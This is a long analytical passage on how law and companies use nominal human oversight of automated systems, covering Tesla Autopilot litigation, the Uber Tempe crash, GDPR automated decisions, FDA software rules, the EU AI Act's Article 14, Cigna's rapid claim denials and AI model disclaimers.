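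A crash still counts in the official figures when the system switches off this late. NHTSA's June 2021 crash-reporting order requires manufacturers to report qualifying crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In its published safety statistics, Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system switched off within five seconds before impact. NHTSA's investigation also counted the 111 crashes in which Autosteer had already switched off.

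It would also be a poor defence in court, because the car's records show when Autopilot stopped, and no driver can recognise a danger and avoid it in under a second.

The timing also has more ordinary explanations. A driver who brakes or grabs the wheel at the last moment switches off Autopilot, and the software may shut itself off when it can no longer find a safe path. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of the 16 crashes, so another system may have taken over in some of them. NHTSA's published findings include no document in which the company gives liability as the reason for the timing.

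The more serious problem for oversight is that Autopilot kept driving until just before impact. In crashes with available video, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, but because Autopilot kept driving, an inattentive driver had no reason to look up.

### The Uber test crash in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The car had a paid operator whose job was to watch the road and intervene. The NTSB published its full report in 2019.

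The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and the classification changed several times. With each change, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not determine that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings.

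The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting in such an emergency, because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The car sounded an alert and began to slow with 0.2 seconds left, and it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies that needed hard braking. It had disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations for the NTSB, Volvo's braking system prevented the collision in most versions of the scenario.

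The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, including most of the last six seconds. She took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after it.

Until late 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to monitor the software and record problems. It then gave both jobs to one person, so there was no longer a colleague in the car who might have noticed the operator using a phone. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

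The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The one-second delay and the disabled brakes made the car more dependent on the operator, while the staffing change made her less likely to be alert. The NTSB's findings suggest that Uber added the delay and disabled the brakes because of false alarms and technical interference. They do not suggest that Uber did so to limit its liability.

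Prosecutors charged only the operator. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the case because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury in Maricopa County indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

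Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She had far more control than the technicians who used the Therac-25, and she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But she was the only person to face criminal punishment for a failure that the NTSB also traced to her employer's decisions. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. It later installed driver monitoring systems to detect inattention and went back to putting two people in each car, so it could have supervised its operators more closely before the crash.

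### A driver who overrode the system

The crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 is a reason not to assume that the automation was in control. A Tesla Model 3 drove straight through a junction where it should have turned, crashed into a house and killed 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police that he had been using the car's automated driving system and, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, that he had passed out.

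Avila's family sued Tesla and the driver within a week. They sought more than $1 million plus punitive damages, and their argument resembled the one that had succeeded in *Benavides* (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*).

Data from the car later showed that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The car was going more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Prosecutors had charged the driver with manslaughter two weeks before the NTSB published these findings, Covering Katy reports.

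The evidence so far suggests that the driver caused the speed by pressing the accelerator, so "failure to supervise" describes this crash poorly, and a better attention check might have made no difference. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or why he pressed the pedal. A driver who had lost consciousness or mistaken the accelerator for the brake could have left the same data. The NTSB may also consider whether the car should accept full acceleration towards the end of a residential street.

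Access to data matters a great deal in such disputes. After the Williston crash, investigators needed Tesla's software to read the car's records, and the NTSB concluded that nobody could independently verify such data without the manufacturer's involvement. Four days after the Katy crash, Tesla announced that the driver had used the accelerator. The NTSB confirmed this three weeks later, but until then the family had no official finding to compare with Tesla's account.

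### Agreeing to supervise on a screen

Some cars, like Banner's Tesla, make drivers agree to supervise a system before they can switch it on. *Legal issues in automated vehicles* (Pattinson, Chen and Basu, 2020) examined whether a manufacturer could use such an agreement to settle in advance who would be liable for a crash.

Pattinson and colleagues focused on English-style common law, under which a person who willingly accepts a known risk may be unable to claim for the resulting harm. This defence requires the driver to understand the nature and extent of the risk, including how hard it is to regain awareness of the road after a period of automated driving, so tapping "I agree" is not enough. The defence also does not cover manufacturing defects. They argue that consent may be invalid even when the manufacturer provides all the right information, if it presents that information in a way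 that drivers are known not to absorb.

Research on other screens suggests that many drivers will not absorb it. In one experiment, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Most skipped the privacy policy, and 98 percent missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment. Other research found that airline passengers may ignore safety videos, even though these are short and concern their own survival.

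These studies are indirect evidence, because a driver may take a warning about a car more seriously than a website's terms. Pattinson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know enough about how well drivers understand safety information and legal conditions on such screens. *Unsafe At Any Level* quotes more direct evidence from a survey of 1,212 owners of cars with driver assistance. The survey found that many were willing to look away from the road or do other things while the system was on, and suggested that they might not understand that they still had to pay attention.

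Misunderstanding cannot be the whole explanation, since Huang knew that Autopilot made errors at the place where he died. Pattinson and colleagues propose special training for drivers as a partial remedy. Unlike a consent screen, training could teach drivers what a system cannot do and let them practise taking over. But the earlier research on automation bias gives little reason to expect trained drivers to keep watching the road on a long, uneventful trip.

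## Does telling the driver to supervise protect the manufacturer in court?

A consent screen that teaches the driver little can still help the manufacturer in court. The manufacturer argues that the driver alone caused the crash by looking away despite instructions to supervise in the manual, on the screen and on the dashboard. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* observes that every fatal Autopilot crash has involved a distracted driver, so Tesla has had facts to support this defence each time.

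The defence worked in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, where the jury found that Tesla bore no blame. The driver had been drinking, and jurors blame drunk drivers easily, so the verdict is a poor guide to how they would treat a sober driver who trusted the car too much. The warnings also helped Tesla avoid punitive damages in *Banner*.

Tesla can defeat an injured driver's claim without persuading jurors that the driver was entirely at fault. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that under most states' comparative fault rules, a driver who bears two-thirds of the blame collects nothing. The manufacturer loses this advantage when the injured person is a bystander, who never agreed to supervise the car. *Benavides v. Tesla* was the first Autopilot trial over the death of a bystander.

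### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was on Card Sound Road, which has two lanes, no central divider and little lighting. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but he could still turn it on on Card Sound Road. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

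The car limited its cruise control to 45 miles per hour on such roads. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 while Autosteer kept steering. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also disabled emergency braking.

McGee then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alert and did not brake. Autopilot disengaged 1.65 seconds before impact, about 150 feet away at that speed, and showed a visual alert while McGee was looking at the floor. The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with severe injuries.

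McGee's statements supported Tesla's defence. He told police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He agreed that he knew it was his job to notice stop signs, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, which takes 11 seconds to cover at 62 miles per hour.

Tesla's records supported the other side. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had accumulated 23 strikeouts for ignoring attention warnings. Each one disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive, but he had found he could restore it by pulling over, shifting into Park and then back into Drive. On the final trip, he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings. Under the five-strikeout limit Tesla introduced later, he would have lost Autopilot well before his twenty-third strikeout.

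### What the judge let the jury decide

Before the trial, Tesla asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim that no reasonable jury could accept. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of the four claims and sent the other two to trial.

The main claim was design defect. Two experts for the plaintiffs, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, criticised the car on three grounds:

- Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for.
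- Its driver monitoring did not keep drivers attentive.
- The car neither warned McGee nor braked for obstacles it had detected.

Tesla replied that under SAE's guidance for Level 2 systems, the driver alone decides when and where to use each feature. It said the experts were in effect calling Autopilot defective because it did not stop drivers from being irresponsible. The plaintiffs answered that General Motors had already limited its Super Cruise system to suitable roads.

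Bloom rejected the argument that McGee was the only cause. She held that an injury can have several legal causes, and that admitting responsibility for operating the car safely does not make a driver solely responsible. The plaintiffs had enough evidence for a jury to find that Autopilot's design had made McGee complacent.

Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Moore conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe even without Autopilot, and that drivers of ordinary cars also run that stop sign. Cummings said it would be speculative to say what McGee would have done with his phone in a car without the feature. Bloom replied that the plaintiffs could reach a jury without ruling out the possibility that he would have crashed anyway. They still had no comparison with manual driving to show how much Autopilot added to the risk.

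On the failure-to-warn claim, Tesla argued that a manufacturer need not warn of an obvious danger, and that everyone knows a driver has to watch the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether an ordinary person would recognise the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Tesla's publicity had encouraged that reliance, and two days before the crash its chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

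Nothing suggests that McGee heard this prediction, but the test of obviousness depends on an average buyer. In a German survey Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself. The same share of the two million cars Tesla recalled in 2023 would be about 140,000.

McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would help him avoid crashes. Bloom reasoned that McGee could see himself as the captain, with final responsibility for the trip, and still expect his copilot to step in. His admission that he was in charge therefore did not prove that he understood what the car would fail to do.

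Bloom then examined the warnings. The on-screen messages did not mention injury or death. Florida law expects a warning to describe the serious harm that may follow, so she considered these messages closer to instructions than warnings. The manual mentioned death many times, and its wording seemed clear. McGee had never read it, which would normally defeat the claim. But Cummings testified that the electronic manual was hard to use, so a jury could decide that McGee had not read the warnings partly because of how Tesla presented them.

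A dashboard message that appears at every activation is more likely to reach the driver than a page in the manual, yet under this reasoning it may count for less in court because it leaves out the consequences. This could encourage Tesla to add "serious injury or death" to the message, which would improve its legal position but would not help a driver know when to look up.

The manufacturing defect claim failed because nobody had evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. The plaintiffs had suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, but Bloom said they still needed proof, even though the technology was new. Their negligent misrepresentation claim also failed, because Florida requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said.

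Bloom allowed the request for punitive damages, although the state appeal court had refused one in *Banner* four months earlier. She found evidence, missing from *Banner*, that Tesla knew of the danger, that other manufacturers had avoided it, and that Tesla could have done so too. Tesla had not followed the NTSB's 2017 advice to restrict Autopilot to suitable conditions.

The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla delayed fixing the problems so that its cars could collect more driving data, which would improve the product and raise profits. If they were right, a commercial motive explains the lack of road restrictions better than fear of lawsuits does.

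### How the jury divided responsibility

The jury found Tesla liable on 1 August 2025, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's commentary *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). The jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those from Benavides Leon's death at $59 million, a total of $129 million.

Tesla's share of the compensation was therefore 33% of $129 million, or $42.57 million. Insurance Journal reports that $23.1 million of this was for Angulo and $19.5 million for the estate. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum.

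Blaming the driver saved Tesla about $86 million in compensation, because McGee was assigned 67 percent of the fault. But it did not reduce the punitive award, which makes up 82 percent of the judgment.

Robertson had argued a year earlier that existing product liability law allows courts to divide responsibility between drivers and manufacturers. The driver has a duty to supervise, and the manufacturer has a separate duty to design for foreseeable carelessness, so a jury can find that both failed. *Benavides* followed this pattern. Judge Bloom applied Florida's ordinary rules on defects, warnings and causation, and the jury divided fault by percentage, as it might after any collision.

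The split is weak evidence that people blame operators too much. It comes from one jury, and nobody has an independent measure of the right percentages. McGee also had much more control than the operators in Elish's clearest examples. He had 11 seconds to see the junction, which was only a few miles from his home, and he had chosen to override the speed limit on his cruise control. Two-thirds of the blame does not seem excessive. A better candidate for a moral crumple zone would be a driver who was watching the road and had a second or two to correct a sudden swerve.

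### Tesla's case against the verdict

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the verdict defied "basic Florida tort law, the Due Process Clause, and common sense". McGee was speeding in the dark and admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla said the plaintiffs were faulting the car for not stopping while he was pressing the accelerator. It argued that no change to Autopilot would have altered such reckless behaviour, and that experts who said otherwise were guessing.

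Tesla also argued that no other car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Its expert, Ryan Harrington, had tested whether a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from that year would warn of a parked car or brake for it. Bloom had excluded the daylight tests, run at 25 miles per hour, but she admitted tests run at night at about 61 miles per hour. Tesla said none of the cars could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed.

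These tests are good evidence against the claim that Tesla should have provided better automatic braking. They don't address the other two alleged defects, which were that Tesla allowed Autosteer on Card Sound Road and that it let McGee restore Autosteer after every strikeout.

Tesla said that no comparable car in 2019 combined road restrictions, camera-based driver monitoring and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Under Florida law, courts judge a design by what was known when the product was made, which protects manufacturers from hindsight. But even if no car had all three features, a single reasonable alternative could be enough for the plaintiffs, and General Motors already restricted the roads on which its system worked.

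The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other business groups, makes a stronger version of the argument. It contends that ordinary buyers would not have expected these features because they were not widely available in 2019. That is a good answer under the consumer expectations test, but it is less persuasive under the risk-utility test, which depends more on feasible alternatives than on what buyers expect.

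In its broadest argument, Tesla said that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. If manufacturers have to pay whenever one of those reckless drivers crashes, Tesla argued, they may leave the feature out, and more people will die. The Chamber adds that some of the proposed remedies have dangers of their own. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it.

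This is a serious objection to liability for missing automatic brakes. It applies less to limits on where Autopilot works or longer suspensions for drivers who ignore warnings, since neither makes a car brake suddenly. A manufacturer worried about another *Benavides* could adopt both and still offer the feature to careful drivers on suitable roads, though it might annoy some customers.

Tesla also said that the jury had turned against it because of irrelevant evidence, including Musk's predictions, other accidents and accusations that the company had hidden crash data. It noted that Bloom had found no bad faith in its handling of the data. But Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025, two months after the motion, for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An independent researcher had recovered crash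 data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

Finally, Tesla challenged the size of the award. The jury had valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, though his lawyers had asked for $54 million. On punitive damages, Tesla said that *Banner* was a nearly identical case and that federal judges applying Florida law had to follow it. It also argued that the main evidence for punishment had not held up at trial, and that the punitive award was almost 10,000 times the comparable federal penalty of $21,000 per vehicle.

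### The appeal

Bloom upheld the judgment in February 2026, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, the same day the business groups filed theirs.

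A manufacturer can be responsible for a minority of a harm and still have behaved recklessly. The jury's finding that the driver was primarily responsible therefore doesn't rule out punitive damages against Tesla, although the Washington Legal Foundation argued in the appeal that they make no sense given that finding. It is harder to say whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to meet Florida's standard for punitive damages, and two courts have reached different conclusions on different evidence.

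The court could also keep the verdict and reduce the award. Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla and the three states apply that limit to Tesla's share of the compensation, which would cap punitive damages at about $128 million, below the punitive award. If the limit applied to the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million, and the award would already be well under it. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of its share, and that the total compensation should be no more than $69 million.

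The table shows what Tesla would owe under each outcome, in millions of dollars and before interest.

| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | 42.6 | 200.0 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
| Total compensation cut to $69 million, punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | 22.8 | 22.8 | 45.5 |
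| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| Court finds Tesla not liable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the trial, Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer. To pay less than that, even before legal costs, it would have to get either the punitive damages removed or both parts of the award greatly reduced.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no decision was known by early December 2026. Tesla's supporters have also tried to change the law through a Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee in March 2026.

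### Why Tesla settles other cases

Tesla had settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits by February 2026, according to Electrek, including one over the death of a 15-year-old in California. It had settled with Walter Huang's family earlier, just before trial, for an undisclosed sum.

These settlements do not show that Autopilot was defective or that Tesla thought it was. A company that expects to win at trial may still settle to avoid the risk of losing. For example, if Tesla saw a 20 percent chance of another $243 million judgment, its expected loss would be nearly $49 million, so settling for $30 million would make financial sense. Settling would also let Tesla avoid handing over more internal documents.

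When Tesla settles, it keeps the questions raised in *Benavides* away from other juries. Courts then don't rule on its design choices, as has often happened with aircraft autopilot manufacturers, so other carmakers learn little about which safeguards a court would consider adequate.

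## When does a legally required human approval become a formality?

Tesla requires its drivers to supervise its driving automation. In other fields, the law gives companies a reason to involve a person in automated decisions, because some rules treat a decision more leniently when a person makes it. Unless such a rule also sets a standard for that person's work, someone who clicks "approve" without looking is worth as much to the company as someone who studies the case, and costs far less.

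Suppose an insurer decides 100,000 claims a year by computer, and the extra legal duties for fully automated decisions, such as explanations and appeals, would cost it $5 a claim. If a three-second review by someone paid $60 an hour were enough to avoid those duties, it would cost 5 cents a claim and save the insurer $495,000 a year. If the law instead required a proper review that took ten minutes, each would cost $10, and the insurer would spend less by fully automating its decisions and accepting the duties. Requiring proper review might therefore leave fewer people in the process, but claimants would get explanations and appeals.

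*The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) draws a similar lesson from five case studies. Lawmakers who responded to automation by simply adding or removing a human often harmed the value they wanted to protect.

### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. These duties do not apply when a human makes the decision, so whether a company must meet them depends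 on how "solely" is interpreted.

European data protection regulators stated in their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) considered a subtler case, in which the computer and the person belonged to different companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. After a lender turned her down, a woman known as OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions.

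The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe applicants no explanation, and the bank could not give them one because it generally does not have the information. A loan officer without that information can't check the score either, even with more time to review the file.

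Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the ruling rests on the factual finding that banks nearly always follow the score. But the rate of agreement is an imperfect sign of whether review is a formality. A careful officer would agree with a very accurate score almost every time, and a bank could lower its rate of agreement by approving a few low-scoring applicants at random. The Court set no minimum amount of examination for the bank's decision to count as human.

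In its answer to OQ, SCHUFA tried to place the decision, and the duties that come with it, on someone else. That doesn't show that SCHUFA organised its business for that purpose. Credit agencies have ordinary commercial reasons to sell scores and leave the lending to banks.

The Court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Duties to explain automated decisions help customers, but they also give companies a stronger incentive to be able to say that a person decided.

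AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects to a European Commission proposal that it says would make automated decisions easier. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, a draft compromise among EU governments in early 2026 appeared to drop the proposed change to Article 22. Lighter duties would give companies less reason to add a nominal reviewer, but only by weakening the protection that the reviewer helps them avoid.

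### Medical software that a doctor can check

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some medical software from regulation as a device. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or from sensors such as heart monitors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
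- Its maker intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, and not to rely primarily on it.

The FDA (2026) interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, last revised on 29 January 2026. For the fourth condition, it recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, what data they used and how well the software performed. It also recommends that the software alert the doctor to missing or unexpected patient data.

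The guidance accounts for human limits in one respect. Software for critical, urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, partly because of automation bias. According to the National Law Review, earlier guidance dealt with urgency mainly under the third condition, which concerns what the software recommends. Moving urgency to the fourth condition ties it to whether a person can check the software's advice.

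The guidance is less demanding about whether doctors check the software's recommendations. Makers can put much of the explanation in the labelling instead of on the screen, where doctors may never read it, just as McGee never read the Tesla manual. Makers may need to test the software with users "in some cases". A maker can therefore often qualify by making the information available, without measuring how many doctors open it or use it to catch a wrong recommendation. The guidance is also not binding, and makers may meet the condition in other ways.

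In 2012, Ridgely and Greenberg considered FDA review as one way to give a shorter list of drug-interaction alerts legal weight. In 2016, Congress exempted much of this software from FDA regulation. The FDA gives drug-interaction warnings as an example of software that can qualify for the exemption.

Designing a product to qualify for this exemption spares its maker the cost and delay of device regulation, but it doesn't stop patients from suing. The maker even gives up the protection from state lawsuits that full FDA approval can provide, so fear of lawsuits doesn't explain the design. A maker may still hope that a jury will blame a doctor who had the chance to review the advice, but that motive is only an inference.

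The same incentive could arise under rules for newer products. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper weighs how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) supports this approach. If independence raises a product's risk rating, a maker could lower the rating by adding a doctor's approval. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want the FDA to hold developers rather than doctors responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools.

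### What Article 14 requires of an interface

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires every "high-risk" AI system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, rather than offering lighter treatment to companies that add a person. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit, policing and medical devices. The text below comes from the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the July 2026 amendments.

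The provider (the company that develops the system) must include "appropriate human-machine interface tools". The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

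Article 14 also requires providers to help people "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since Skitka's students knew their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The benefit of the second check depends on that separation. If each person misses 20 percent of false matches, only 4 percent get past both when they work independently, but 20 percent do when the second person copies the first. Lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in those fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

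Under Article 6, some systems in the listed fields are not classed as high-risk if they do not materially influence a decision, for example because they only do preparatory work. A company could try to avoid the high-risk category by pointing to a human decision-maker as evidence that its system only prepares the file. *SCHUFA* suggests that European judges would ask how strongly that person relied on the system.

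Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments that came into force on 27 July postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that European standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament research service's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

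Without those standards, companies have little official guidance on what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how difficult it is to define when an overseer has recognised automation bias or understands a system's limits well enough. A company could document that it trained its reviewers and gave them a stop button without knowing how many errors they catch.

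### 1.2 seconds per denial

The best-known measurement of a nominal review comes from Cigna, an American health insurer. In many states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer can reject it on medical grounds. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, described a Cigna system called PxDx. The system checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna would pay for the test or treatment. It sent mismatches to a company doctor, who could reject them in batches.

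Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes a claim. A doctor cannot open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, let alone decide whether an unusual diagnosis justified the test.

Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Patients could still receive an unexpected bill. The code comparison may have been right in most cases, since the average review time shows that doctors examined very little but doesn't measure how often they were wrong.

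In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025, the judge dismissed parts of the case but let others proceed, including an argument that the denials violated the terms of insurance plans that promised a decision by a medical director. The judge was deciding only whether the claims were plausible at that stage, so the ruling does not establish that Cigna broke the law.

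The evidence of motive in this case is better than usual, but it mostly concerns money. ProPublica obtained documents in which Cigna estimated how much it would save by adding a procedure to the list. Cigna involved a doctor because state law required it. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Cigna built the system because it feared lawsuits.

### What is the person there to do?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect of them. It also found that the policies nevertheless make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because officials can answer criticism by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on that human instead of on the agency that adopted the algorithm or the company that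 sold it.

Green proposed replacing this with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that people can oversee it as intended. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, but it would also be slow and expensive, and a short trial might not show how reviewers behave after a year on the job.

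The law may involve a person for reasons other than improving accuracy. In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles a human can play and argue that lawmakers seldom say which one they want. The last column of the table below applies these roles to an approval that takes about a second.

| Role | What the person contributes | Can a one-second approval do this? |
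|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches errors, bias and unusual cases | No |
| Resilience | Acts as a backup when the system fails | No |
| Justificatory | Makes the decision legitimate by giving reasons | No |
| Dignitary | Ensures that people are not treated as mere data | No |
| Accountability | Can be held responsible | Yes |
| Stand-in | Shows that a human took part | Yes |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Barely |
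| Warm body | Keeps a human job in existence | Yes |
| Interface | Helps those affected deal with the system | No |

A hurried reviewer can still help a company defend itself, for example by taking responsibility or showing that a human took part, but does almost nothing for the person affected. Crootof, Kaminski and Price therefore want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of human and machine, including the reviewer's training, time and authority, and to stop treating adding a human as a remedy in itself.

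The dignitary role is the strongest reason to keep a human who does not improve accuracy. Someone who has lost a benefit or been refused a loan may want to put their case to a person who can understand it, answer it and change the result, which a computer with the same error rate does not offer. A known decision-maker can also explain the decision in court or to an elected body, and an organisation that keeps people in practice has staff who can step in when the computer fails.

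Human review can provide these benefits and still harm other claimants if the reviewers make more mistakes than the computer. One way to limit this harm is to let the computer decide first and give a full human hearing to anyone who asks, much as Article 22 does for decisions based on a contract or consent. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected about 5 percent of patients to appeal. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals. Spending ten minutes on each appeal would take 2,500 hours, compared with 50,000 hours for reviewing every denial. But the other 95 percent of patients would get no human review, including people who were wrongly refused and did not know they could object.

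### Disclaimers and permission prompts

Users of AI assistants are in a similar position to Cigna's doctors, except that they aren't employed as reviewers. ChatGPT has displayed a message below its chat box that reads, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024) also make users responsible for checking whether an answer is accurate and suitable before they rely on it or share it.

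A disclaimer that the assistant can make mistakes is true, and it may correct a new user who thinks the assistant is always right. But because it is the same for every answer, it does not help users identify the wrong ones. Checking every answer would use up much of the time the assistant saves.

Disclaimers have already helped a company in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), an American radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT told a journalist, falsely, that someone had accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings meant that a reasonable reader would not take the answer as fact. The journalist had checked the story and never published it, so we can infer little from the case about users who believe what they read.

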